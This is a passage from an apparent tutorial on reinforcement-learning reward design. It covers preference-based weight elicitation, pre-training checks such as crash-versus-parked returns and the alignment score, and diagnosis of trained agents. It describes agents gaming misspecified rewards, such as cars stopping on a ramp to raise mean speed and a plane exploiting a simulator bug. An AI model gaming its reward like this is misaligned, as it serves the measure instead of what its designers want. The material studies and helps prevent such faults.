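| $6.68 | no | 22.5° to 33.8° |
| $5.35 | no | 22.5° to 28.1° |
| $4.73 | yes | 25.3° to 28.1° |
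| $5.03 | no | 25.3° to 26.7° |
| $4.88 | yes | 26.0° to 26.7° |

Seven answers reduce the range to 90/2⁷ degrees, or about 0.7. The program now knows that ten minutes are worth between $4.88 and $5.03.

With more terms, the region has more dimensions and the program can no longer just take the middle of a range. Shi and Knox use existing algorithms that find a central point of the region and cut through it. One of them uses the analytic centre, the point at which the product of the distances to all the boundaries is largest. The number of questions then grows as

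$$O(n \log \kappa), \qquad \kappa = \frac{nR}{\epsilon}$$

where $n$ is the number of terms, $R$ is the size of the initial region and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. Because of the logarithm, greater precision is cheap, and halving the acceptable error adds only about the same number of questions each time. The formula gives only the rate of growth, though, and not an actual number of questions. For a rough idea, a reward with five terms has four ratios to settle, and asking about each ratio separately, as in the table, takes 28 questions.

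The bound applies to the region's size, and a small region can still be long and thin. If the reward also had a term for discomfort and the program asked only about time and money, each answer would halve the region but the weight on discomfort would stay unknown. The program therefore has to vary which outcomes it asks about.

With imagined trips, the program can ask its questions before anyone has trained an agent, and it can round the numbers to make them easier to read. It can also keep the trips realistic, which matters because people may find impossible ones hard to judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this an open question for their own method. They show only pairs that differ in at most two outcomes, guessing that these are easier to compare. Their simulated tests used 1,000 error-free answers or 2,000 noisy ones, far more than most people would give.

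A linear reward can't express every preference, however carefully the designer answers questions about trips. It gives every minute the same value, even though the minute that makes a passenger miss a flight matters much more than the one before it. It also treats a trip that always takes 30 minutes the same as one that is equally likely to take 20 or 40. The designer can't learn from questions about single trips that the passenger would rather have the predictable one. If the designer notices these problems, adding a measure such as minutes late can often solve both.

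### When an answer is wrong

Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that the designer's answers never conflict. They never conflict because every question cuts through the remaining region, so some weights fit both the earlier answers and the new one, whichever way the designer replies. Since this would hold even if the designer tossed a coin for each answer, consistency is not evidence that the answers are correct.

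Suppose the designer misreads the first question and agrees to pay $10 to save ten minutes. The program rules out every angle below 45 degrees, including the true one. The designer answers the next six questions correctly, saying no each time because the prices are all above $10. After seven answers, the program's estimate for ten minutes is between $10.00 and $10.25, about twice the true value. The range is as narrow as before, and no answer contradicts another.

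A program could still treat the run of six noes as a sign that the first answer was wrong. If that answer had been right and all angles above 45 degrees were equally likely, such a run would occur only one time in 64. The program could then repeat the first question, but this would give up the guarantee that the answers never conflict, because a conflict between the two answers is how the mistake would be exposed.

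Mistakes on close calls do much less damage. If the designer wrongly agrees to pay $5.35 and answers everything else correctly, the final range lies just above $5.35, which is close to the true $5. With two terms, the final error is roughly the distance between the true value and the amount in the question that the designer got wrong. Most mistakes are probably of this kind, because close questions are the hardest, but a careless slip on an easy question can cause a much larger error.

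Mistakes are fairly common. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked ten people who used reinforcement learning in their work to compare pairs of videos of a hopping robot. Participants had clear instructions about which behaviour was better, yet 12.8% of their preferences were wrong. If mistakes are independent, a person with that error rate has a 38% chance of getting seven answers in a row right and about a 2% chance of getting 28 right. Comparing two prices may be easier than comparing two videos, but a method that never checks an answer needs an error rate much lower than 12.8%.

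### Keeping the possibility of error

Other methods allow for mistakes by treating each answer as evidence, as the learner described by Ho and colleagues does with feedback. They keep a probability for every possible set of weights. In Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, each answer makes some weights more likely and others less likely, but excludes none of them. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, describe the underlying model of how people choose. For two trips it amounts to

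$$P(A \succ B \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\, w \cdot (x_A - x_B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person with weights $w$ prefers trip A. It is close to 1 if A is much better under those weights and one half if the trips are equally good. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person answers.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the program treats every answer as 90% likely to be right. After the mistaken yes to the $10 question, it calculates odds of 9 to 1 that ten minutes are worth more than $10. If the designer answers no when asked again, the odds return to even, and another no makes them 9 to 1 against. Repeating the question helps correct slips of attention, but a designer who has misunderstood it will make the same mistake every time.

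The drawback is that the program never reaches a region certain to contain the true weights. It can report a range that contains them with, say, 95% probability, but the accuracy of that figure depends on its assumptions about how people make mistakes. Sadigh and colleagues do give a bound on the number of questions needed. Shi and Knox prefer definite weights to probabilities, which makes sense when a computer answers without error, but the probabilistic approach seems better when a person answers.

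### Questions that people can answer

The last rows of the table also show that efficient questions can be very hard to answer. Someone who values ten minutes at $5 can hardly be sure whether to pay $5.03 for them. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point with a robot that is learning how fast a person wants it to move. If the robot treats all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely, asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the range in half, but the person can't tell the difference.

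The probabilistic method of Sadigh and colleagues also has this problem. It chooses questions by volume removal, a criterion that favours questions expected to rule out the most probability. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options gets the best possible score, because each answer has a probability of one half whatever the weights are. In practice the method often avoids such useless questions, but only because its search tends to stop before finding the best score.

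Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by information gain instead:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\right]$$

$H$ measures uncertainty. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the person will answer, and the second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the possible weights. A good question is easy for the person to answer, but the program can't predict the answer. A question comparing two identical trips has a gain of zero, because the person is as unsure of the answer as the program is.

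*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the question types with 15 participants on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions of each type in random order, without knowing which was which. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour that resulted from those questions. But the paper cites later research suggesting that easy questions may make people think the robot hasn't learned something when it has.

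A program can also spare people questions by stopping early. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and stop when no remaining question is useful enough to outweigh its penalty. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) calculate the most each policy could lose, compared with the best alternative, under any reward that still fits the answers. They choose the policy with the smallest such loss and stop when that loss is so small that further answers would hardly improve the agent's behaviour.

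For the car, this can save most of the questions. Suppose the choice is between a motorway and a route that takes 20 minutes longer but costs $4 less. The motorway is better if ten minutes are worth more than $2. The first two answers show that they are worth at least $4.14, so the other five questions make no difference to this choice. Regan and Boutilier found similar savings on small random problems with 50 unknown rewards. With simulated answers, their method found the best policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, while the ranges for the rewards still added up to 68% of their original length.

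Shi and Knox believe theirs is the first reward design method to keep a definite region of weights without conflicts. Regan and Boutilier had already kept a definite region of possible rewards and halved its ranges with yes-or-no questions. However, they asked about rewards for single actions, not weights on outcomes, so Shi and Knox's claim may hold in a narrower sense. Regan and Boutilier left the handling of mistaken answers to future work.

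### Tools for exploring behaviour

Answering a program's questions gives people little control over what they compare. Some researchers have therefore built tools that show many behaviours at once and let the user choose which to examine. *Interactive Reward Tuning* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy that takes the reward weights as an input, so it can show the behaviour for new weights without retraining. The tool runs the policy with many sets of weights and displays each run as a point on a map, with similar behaviours close together. When the user selects a group of points, the tool shows sample videos, the weights that produced them and graphs of the robot's movements.

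In their example, a user wants a simulated walking robot to do the splits. The reward has four terms: the angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, straight legs and a straight torso. The user first looks at a large group of behaviours in which the robot holds its body straight and falls over. The user can see why from that group's weights, which put too much emphasis on keeping the legs and torso straight. A second group looks more promising, but in some of its behaviours the robot tips over at the end. The user filters these out by the height of the torso and ends up with weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2.

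This connection between behaviour and weights could help non-experts work out which weight to change. But the researchers tested the tool only on simulated users. In a search among 200 points, the simulated users needed 15 questions on average to reach a score of 0.95 or 0.97 out of 1, depending on how the simulation modelled human error. Comparisons of single pairs reached 0.93 or 0.90. The test assumed that the map captured the similarities between behaviours well and that users could estimate the average quality of a group. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the tool requires some skill in visual analysis, and that training people to use it might take longer than asking them to compare pairs.

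A later tool, from an overlapping team, does have a user study. Kompatscher and colleagues had ten participants spend 21 minutes comparing ordinary pairs of behaviours and 21 minutes using an interface that arranged behaviours in a tree and let them compare whole groups. Comparing groups produced 86.7% more preferences, with slightly fewer errors (10.8% against 12.8%). The resulting robots earned a higher average reward (1,043 against 648), but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. Participants found the group interface more useful but harder to use, and one of the most successful called it "more cognitively demanding".

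All ten participants had at least a year's experience with reinforcement learning, and the researchers recommend the tool for well-trained users. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), which gives people a score for how well their weights match an expert's preferences, also studied practitioners. These tools use people's choices to learn what they want. Most such methods assume that people's preferences stay the same throughout, and *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) states this assumption explicitly.

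Simpler tools have worked with a wider range of people. In Palan and colleagues' study, 15 participants steered a robot arm by remote control to show it a task, then compared its attempts. Training the arm took each person about half an hour. Participants thought it did the task better than an arm trained on demonstrations alone, but they did not find the method easier to use. Many had trouble steering the arm, and several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each new comparison. Questions about imagined trips would avoid both problems, since the designer has nothing to steer and the program only has to choose a few numbers.

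## Checking a reward before an agent is trained

Training is usually the slowest part of the cycle. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* reports that a full-strength racing agent takes about ten days to train on a high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. A designer who learns only after training that the reward favours crashing has wasted those ten days. Before training, a designer can calculate the return of any trajectory, including an imaginary one, so a few minutes of arithmetic can catch many mistakes.

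### Comparing outcomes that everyone ranks the same way

Knox compares two cases. In one, a car earns +1 for each of four steps of progress, then crashes and receives -1. In the other, the car stays parked and receives 0. The first case totals +3, so an agent earns more by crashing than by staying parked. The reward is wrong because nobody wants an agent to prefer the crash.

The -1 looks like a punishment if the designer grades the crash by itself, as most of the trained participants in the study by Booth and colleagues would have done, and the problem appears only in the total. Raising the penalty to 5 fixes this pair, since the drive that ends in a crash now totals -1, but a car that crashes after ten steps of progress still totals +5. The designer therefore has to check the longest drive the car might make. One published reward in Knox's slides gives up to 1 per step for speed and subtracts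 10 for a collision, so 11 steps at top speed outweigh a crash.

Knox and colleagues ran this check on driving research from 2017 to 2020. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten papers they studied most closely. In seven of the nine, a car that crashed halfway to its destination had a higher return than one that stayed parked. Specialists wrote these papers, so expertise evidently did not prevent the mistake.

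The check works best with pairs on which everyone strongly agrees. If the reward gets even one of these pairs wrong, it has a flaw, and the flaw is probably serious if people care a lot about the difference. For any reward that an agent can collect more than once, a useful pair is a run that finishes the task and a run that keeps collecting the reward without finishing. Comparing two such runs would have exposed the flaws in both the +1 reward on the grid and the reward for the boat that went round in circles.

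### How much risk a reward allows

A reward can pass this check and still allow far too many crashes. To find out how many, the designer needs three outcomes: a bad one (A), a safe default such as staying parked (B), and a good one (C). Knox and colleagues look for the probability of success, $p$, at which taking the gamble is exactly as good as the default:

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{G(B)-G(A)}{G(C)-G(A)}$$

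They call $p$ the indifference point. For the car with returns of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and -50 for a crash, $p$ is 50/60, so the limit is one crash in six attempts.

Few people have a feel for such probabilities, so Knox and colleagues convert them to distances. For each crash there are $p/(1-p)$ completed trips, and the crash itself happens halfway through a trip. If a trip is $d$ kilometres long, then

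$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) d$$

In the example, the result for a 10 km trip is (5 + 0.5) × 10 = 55 km, so the reward would favour driving even if the car crashed every 55 km.

None of the nine published rewards required a car to drive as safely as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the strictest allowed a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as these drivers do. That gap is far too large to be explained by the fact that the figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, or that one of the nine papers concerned a racing game, where real-world safety hardly matters. One of the two rewards that passed the first check gives 1 for crossing an intersection and -10 for a collision. Ignoring a small penalty per step, it allows up to one crash in 11 crossings.

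The designer can also calculate the penalty from an acceptable distance per crash. If trips are 10 km long, one crash per million kilometres means 99,999.5 completed trips for each crash. If the other two returns stay the same, the crash penalty has to be 10 × 99,999.5, or almost a million.

Such a large penalty can cause trouble in training, because an agent that still crashes on most trips will correctly learn not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. They object to leaving the penalty low permanently, because the final reward should reflect the risk people accept, not the skill of an untrained agent.

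The learning setup can also undo a correct penalty. Some setups clip rewards, which means replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Knox gives the example of a reward with -1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If the program clips everything to between -1 and 1, the collision penalty becomes -1, and the agent does better to drive than not to drive whenever it crashes less than half the time. The designer should therefore run these checks on the rewards the agent receives.

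### Looking through the terms

Knox and colleagues list eight checks, some of which require only reading the reward's terms. If the reward omits an outcome, the agent has no incentive to pursue or avoid it. For example, a car rewarded only for progress may brake and accelerate violently because the reward omits passenger comfort.

Two terms may also overlap. For example, a penalty for stops can overlap with the trip cost. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, deleting the first would leave out injuries to other people, and deleting the second would leave out ordinary wear. The cleaner solution is to split the collision term into its parts and remove the repair costs from it.

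The third thing to look for is a hint about how to do the task. Of the 19 driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 clearly included such hints. One hint penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. None of the eight papers they examined in detail kept the hints separate from the true reward. Separating them lets the designer run the earlier checks on the true reward alone, then see whether adding the hints changes the results.

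### Scoring many comparisons at once

A single pair gives a yes or no answer. To compare two imperfect rewards, it helps to know how often each one agrees with the designer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Someone first says which trajectory is better in each of several pairs, or that the two are equally good. The program then works out the returns and compares the two sets of answers:

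$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward order the same way, and $Q$ is the number they order in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score is 1 for full agreement and -1 for complete disagreement.

The driving example compares four things: arriving, staying parked, crashing, and a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing. They form six pairs. With a return of -50 for a crash, the reward ranks the gamble above staying parked, which most people would not do. It ranks the other five pairs correctly, so the score is (5 - 1)/6, or about 0.67.

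Changing the return for a crash changes the score:

| Return for a crash | Average return of the gamble | Score | Crash risk at which driving stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| -50 | 4 | 0.67 | 1 in 6 |
| -90 | 0 | 0.91 | 1 in 10 |
| -100 | -1 | 1.00 | 1 in 11 |

With a crash reward of -90, the gamble and the parked car have the same expected reward, so the score is 5/√(6 × 5). At -100 the score is perfect, yet the agent would still earn more on average by driving with a one-in-twelve chance of a crash than by staying parked. The six pairs included only one level of risk, so the score can't detect mistakes at other levels.

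The score also weights every pair equally. If a reward orders 99 of 100 pairs correctly but ranks a fatal crash above a late arrival, it scores 0.98. Designers should therefore treat the pairs on which everyone agrees as separate requirements, and score only the rewards that meet all of them.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that the safe form of shaping by Ng, Harada and Russell leaves the score unchanged, provided that both trajectories in each pair start from the same situation. Over an endless trajectory, the bonuses cancel except for the potential of the starting point, $s_0$:

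$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

If the two trajectories start in different places, shaping can reverse their order even though the best behaviour stays the same.

Adding a constant to every reward can change which behaviour the reward function favours. On the grid, where each step earns -1, someone who prefers positive numbers might add 2 to every step. Each step would then earn +1, so a longer route would earn more than a shorter one. Knox notes that such a shift is harmless only when all trajectories from a given situation have the same length.

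### How many comparisons it takes

The trajectories should show different behaviour, because similar runs can't show how the reward scores anything else. Muslimani and colleagues took theirs from partly trained agents and suggest human demonstrations as another source. On a small grid with food and water, they calculated scores for 54 reward functions using trajectory sets of different sizes. Scores from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200, and using 25 trajectories raised this to 0.93. Ranking 12 trajectories gives 66 pairwise comparisons, so a person can produce a fairly stable score in one sitting, at least for a task this simple.

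A stable score doesn't necessarily predict which reward will train the better agent. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* tested whether it does. In each round, its system wrote ten rewards and trained agents only on the five with the highest scores. The preferences came from an AI model that judged racing agents from video and driving data. The model agreed with human experts 74% of the time, compared with 79% agreement among the experts.

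The score predicted the model's preferences between trained agents comfortably better than chance only when it was calculated from about 100 preferences or more. The main experiment had collected at most 40 per run, so the researchers concluded that the filter had probably helped little. Even 100 may be optimistic, because they tested the predictions on the same pool of preferences they had used to calculate the scores.

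### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps people choose a reward. They recruited 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning and gave them a ranking of 12 runs on the food-and-water grid. They told participants to treat the ranking as an expert's, though it came from the task's own performance measure. Each participant made four choices between two rewards in each of three conditions.

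| What participants saw | Chose the better reward | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two rewards | 65% | 3.19 | 661 s |
| The rewards and their scores | 93% | 1.96 | 334 s |
| The rewards, scores and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 393 s |

Without the score, more than half of the participants did no better than guessing. The differences in time were not statistically significant and don't include the time an expert would need to rank the runs.

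The two rewards in most pairs also differed greatly in quality. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained with one reward went without hunger for roughly 30 to 52 steps on average, while agents trained with the other did so for fewer than two. The study therefore mainly shows that the score helps people avoid a useless reward, and gives less evidence on whether it helps them choose between two decent ones.

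Eight of the 11 participants liked the version with the plot best. The plot showed each run's position in the expert's ranking and in the reward's ranking, and one participant valued seeing exactly which runs were out of place. This detail matters even more when revising a reward, because a person can't tell from a score of 0.67 what to change.

### Tuning eight weights

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* used a harder task. Another 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, tuned a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. They set the weights for all eight terms of the reward, which included distance to the pad, speed, tilt, engine use, crashing and landing safely.

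One of the paper's authors acted as the expert and chose the better clip in each of 148 pairs. Participants watched 15 of these pairs to learn what the expert wanted. Whenever they changed a weight, they saw the new returns for both clips in every pair. Six of the eleven participants also saw the score. The researchers trained agents only after participants had finished tuning, and measured how often the spacecraft landed on the pad over 125 test runs per reward.

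The average success rate was 0.63 for people who saw the score and 0.20 for those who did not. People who saw the score also rated the work as about 30% less demanding. But they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group. The individual results, in order of final score, show how uneven the benefit was:

| Final score | Landing success | Adjustments | Saw the score |
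|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0% | 79 | no |
| 0.41 | 0% | 54 | no |
| 0.42 | 0% | 16 | yes |
| 0.61 | 0% | 21 | no |
| 0.62 | 100% | 5 | yes |
| 0.64 | 99% | 86 | no |
| 0.68 | 0% | 8 | no |
| 0.73 | 17% | 55 | yes |
| 0.75 | 60% | 19 | yes |
| 0.76 | 100% | 80 | yes |
| 0.81 | 99% | 89 | yes |

All three rewards that scored below 0.5 failed completely. Above 0.6, the score predicted success poorly, since a reward that scored 0.62 always worked and one that scored 0.68 never did. So a low score seems a good reason not to train yet, but a fairly high score is only weak evidence that the reward will work.

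One reason may be that the score doesn't measure how easily an agent can learn from a reward. The reward that scored 0.73 gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else, so an agent that almost never lands safely by chance had little to learn from.

The groups had only five and six people, so one person's result can shift the averages a lot. The difference in success just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04, one-sided test for improvement). The group that saw the score also reported slightly more experience in designing rewards, 5.8 against 5.0 out of 7. This difference was not significant, but with so few people it may still have affected the results.

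Every participant was a specialist and worked from one person's preferences. A lay designer would also have to supply the preferences, and might change them while working. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the score will be misleading if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. Tuning weights by hand may also be unnecessary, since an algorithm that learned them from the 148 preferences reached an average success rate of 0.70.

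### When the reward fits only the pairs

Knox and colleagues warn that trial and error can fit a reward too closely to the learning setup used for testing. A score that involves no agent avoids this problem, but someone who adjusts the weights 44 times while watching the same pairs may still fit the reward too closely to those pairs.

The more weights a reward has, the more easily it can match a designer's comparisons by chance. A linear reward with eight weights can match any set of answers to eight comparisons, even answers decided by coin toss, because eight unknowns can satisfy eight independent equations. Suppose the designer tosses a coin to decide each of 15 comparisons, as many as the Lunar Lander participants watched. If the comparisons are not specially related to each other, a standard counting theorem gives a 60% chance that some set of weights will match all 15 answers. A person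 adjusting the weights by hand may never find that set, but a program probably would. A perfect score on so few pairs is therefore weak evidence that the reward captures what anyone wants.

The usual remedy in machine learning is to hold back some of the data. A designer could judge 30 pairs, tune the weights on 20 and check the other ten only at the end. Ten pairs are a crude test, since a reward that orders 80% of all pairs correctly still has an 11% chance of ordering all ten correctly. They can also be used only once. If the designer changes the weights in response to a bad result, those ten pairs become part of the tuning, and the next test needs new ones.

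### Requirements that a run passes or fails

People often think in requirements instead of comparisons, such as arriving within 30 minutes, spending less than $10 or not hitting anything. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, AAAI 2026) lets designers state a task this way without setting any weights. A pass-fail test checks whether a whole trajectory meets a requirement. An indicative test measures something about the trajectory, such as average speed, so that the agent can improve before it passes any of the pass-fail tests.

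The program uses the tests to rank trajectories. Two that pass every test count as equal. Otherwise, the one that passes more tests ranks higher. If they pass the same number, the program compares them on the hardest test, which is the one past trajectories have passed least often. If they are still tied, it moves on to the next hardest, and then to the indicative tests. The program learns a reward from many such comparisons, and the agent trains on that reward.

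In one experiment, a simulated two-legged robot had to run with its torso upright and at least 1.2 units above the ground. The benchmark's handwritten reward gave height three times as much weight as uprightness, but the robot trained on it didn't stand tall enough. The robot trained on tests ran about as fast and met both requirements, though its performance was less steady. Across several simulated tasks, training on tests matched or beat the handwritten rewards with one learning algorithm, but fell well short of them on some tasks with another.

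Yu and colleagues wrote the tests themselves, using only quantities from the benchmark's own rewards. Their results show that an agent can learn from good tests, but not that a non-expert can write them. Choosing a threshold also requires judgement. Under a 30-minute limit, a 29-minute trip counts as no worse than a 10-minute trip, while a 31-minute trip counts as a failure.

The crash check is useful here too. Under the three requirements above, a drive that hits a cyclist but arrives on time and within budget passes two tests, and so does a parked car. The program breaks the tie in favour of the one that passed the hardest test. Early in training, arriving on time is likely to be harder than not hitting anything, so the program would rank the collision above the parked car. A safer version would put requirements such as avoiding collisions ahead of all the others.

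A designer can also use pass-fail requirements to check an ordinary reward. If the requirements are essential, every run that meets them all should have a higher return than any run that breaks one. The program can search recorded or imagined runs for exceptions and show them to the designer.

### What a lay designer could do alone

If the reward is written as a plain list of points, a non-expert could compare the totals for a crash and a parked car unaided, because this requires only addition and knowing which outcome is worse. They could probably also look for missing outcomes and write simple requirements. The good reading results of Rani and colleagues suggest that such a list is readable, but none of the studies described here tested these checks on non-experts.

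For the risk check, the person has to decide what risk is acceptable, and software should convert the probabilities into more familiar terms. "This reward favours driving even if the car crashes every 55 km" is easier to judge than a probability of five in six. A lay designer needs more help with the alignment score. They can rank 12 videos, but someone has to produce 12 suitably different runs, and there may be none before the first round of training.

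People could check a reward before an agent is trained by judging imagined outcomes, as they do when a program asks them questions to fit the reward's weights. In simulations by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, learning from imagined trajectories took no more preferences than learning from real ones, though real people may find impossible trajectories harder to judge.

Software or a specialist should probably check for hints, overlapping terms and clipped rewards, because the designer would need to know how the program calculates each term to spot them. The software could also save every comparison the designer is certain about and repeat them all after each change to the reward. A designer who raises the reward for progress would then see immediately if crashing had become worthwhile again.

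## Reading the trained agent's behaviour

Checks on paper cover only the behaviour that someone imagined. A trained agent has searched for high returns and may have found something nobody considered. After training, the designer can look at the return, the outcome measures, the separate terms of the reward, and rollouts. Any one of these can look fine while the agent does something unacceptable, so disagreements between them are often the most useful clue.

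### What each signal can show

A curve of the return over training shows whether the agent is getting better at earning the reward, but not whether the reward is right. Of the eight driving papers with shaped rewards that Knox examined closely, three still reported their agents' performance as return. Returns from two versions of a reward also aren't comparable, since doubling every weight doubles the return without changing what the agent does. To find out whether a revision helped, the designer has to compare the old and new agents on the same outcome measures.

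The return is more useful if a person can interpret it. If the reward is -1 per step, the return is the negative of the time taken. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the average return is the probability of winning. If the designer has kept hints separate from the true reward, Knox advises plotting the return with and without them. If only the return with hints rises, the agent is probably learning to collect hints.

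Outcome measures, such as the success rate or the time taken, can expose a bad reward because the designer calculates them separately from the reward. But they cover only what someone decided to measure, and an average can hide a rare disaster.

Plotting each reward term separately shows where the return comes from. If the robot arm has terms for reaching, lifting and holding, a rising curve for reaching and a flat one for lifting suggest that it has learned to hover beside the cube. The size of a reward is a poor guide to its influence. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) gave a Pac-Man agent a reward of 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 or more for a ghost. The agent still concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them. The designer should therefore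 compare each term's total over a whole run.

Only rollouts, of the four, can reveal something nobody thought to measure. But they take time to watch, and a camera doesn't record everything that matters.

### Locating the fault

| Return | Outcome measures | Rollouts | First suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat or worse | Look wrong | The reward |
| Flat | Flat | Look wrong | Learning |
| Rises | Improve | Look wrong | A missing outcome measure |
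| Rises | Poor | Look fine | Something the video doesn't show, or a faulty measure |

A flat return can mean that training was too short, that the agent never found the reward, or that it settled on a safe option, such as keeping a car parked to avoid a large crash penalty. Before blaming the algorithm, the designer should check whether the return is stuck at the value for doing nothing.

Unwanted behaviour can also come from a bug in the environment. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, rewarded a plane in an Atari game for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents survived by exploiting a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level. In this case, someone should fix the simulator before changing the reward.

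When the designer looks at the agent also matters. In another version of the same game, true performance at first rose with the reward, then fell as training continued. A designer who saves the agent at several points in training can find where true performance stopped rising with the reward and compare rollouts from before and after.

### Scoring a known good run

A simple test can often distinguish a reward fault from a learning fault. Ng introduces the problem in lecture slides with a helicopter that learns to fly in a simulator. Its cost function is the squared distance between where it is and where it should be. If the learned controller flies much worse than a human pilot, the engineer could improve the simulator, the cost function or the learning algorithm, and might spend months on the wrong one.

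1cademy's *Optimization Verification for Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions*, which summarises part of Ng's book *Machine Learning Yearning*, describes the test. The engineer scores the pilot's flight and the agent's flight with the same reward function:

$$G(\tau_{\text{good}}) > G(\tau_{\text{agent}}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{improve learning}, \qquad G(\tau_{\text{good}}) \leq G(\tau_{\text{agent}}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{improve the reward}$$

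If the pilot's flight has the higher return, the algorithm failed to find a better flight. If the agent's flight does, the algorithm worked as intended, but the reward ranks the worse flight above the better one.

The good run can come from a person at the controls, a hand-written program or an earlier agent. If the reward depends on only a few outcome measures, the designer can also invent a run, provided that the agent could achieve it. Both runs need the same starting conditions, discount factor and reward clipping. Where chance plays a large part, the designer should compare averages over several runs, because a single good result may be due to luck.

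When a clearly worse run has a higher return than a good one, the reward is misaligned, and more training won't fix it. When the good run has the higher return, that shows only that the reward ranks this pair correctly. Some terrible behaviour that the agent hasn't found yet may still have a higher return than both.

A learning fault may also call for a change to the reward, since an agent can't learn from even an aligned reward if it never receives it. With the robot arm, the designer could start some runs with the cube already in the gripper, or add hints in the safe form described earlier. The test doesn't cover the simulator, but a controller that flies well in simulation and badly outdoors suggests the simulator is the problem.

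### A worked case: the car that would not merge

Pan and colleagues trained agents to control cars joining a highway. The aim was to keep journeys short, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp. The average speed rose because the highway cars, which were far more numerous, no longer had to slow down, but the average journey took longer because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

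To see how a designer could diagnose this, suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, all with 1.5 km to go, and the run ends after ten minutes. The return is the mean of the 21 cars' average speeds.

| | The car merges | The car stops on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each highway car | 25 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Return (mean speed) | 24.8 | 28.6 |
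| Journey of each highway car | 60 s | 50 s |
| Journey of the ramp car | 75 s | 600 s, when the run ends |
| Mean journey | 61 s | 76 s |

During training the return rises to 28.6 while the mean journey lengthens to 76 seconds, so the designer suspects the reward. The designer tests this by taking control of the ramp car and merging. That run has a return of only 24.8, which confirms the suspicion. The agent's return is higher because each of the 20 highway cars drives 5 m/s faster than in the designer's run, while the ramp car drives 20 m/s slower, a net gain of 80 m/s across the 21 cars.

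The test would have given a different result earlier in training. If the ramp car had still been moving at 5 m/s and had slowed the highway traffic to 20 m/s, the return would have been 19.3, less than the 24.8 for merging, and the test would have indicated a learning failure. More training would have raised the return, but by teaching the car to stop on the ramp. Likewise, a designer who tried only the small networks of Pan and colleagues would have seen nothing wrong.

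Rewarding short journeys directly corrects the order, giving merging a return of -61 and stopping -76. But with 53 or more cars on the highway, stopping gives the shorter average journey too, because it saves each highway car 10 seconds and delays the ramp car by 525. A designer who objects to stranding one driver for the sake of the others needs another term, such as a penalty for the longest journey.

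Pan and colleagues distinguish three faults a reward can have, and each needs a different repair. The weights may be wrong, the reward may use the wrong measure (speed instead of journey time), or it may apply the right measure too narrowly, for example only near the merge. They built nine faulty rewards and trained increasingly large networks on them. True performance fell with one of the four rewards that had wrong weights, three of the four that used a wrong measure, and the one that measured too narrowly. Nine hand-made cases can't show how common each fault is, but they are a reason to check the measures before adjusting the weights, even though weights are easier to change.

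### What people can judge from video

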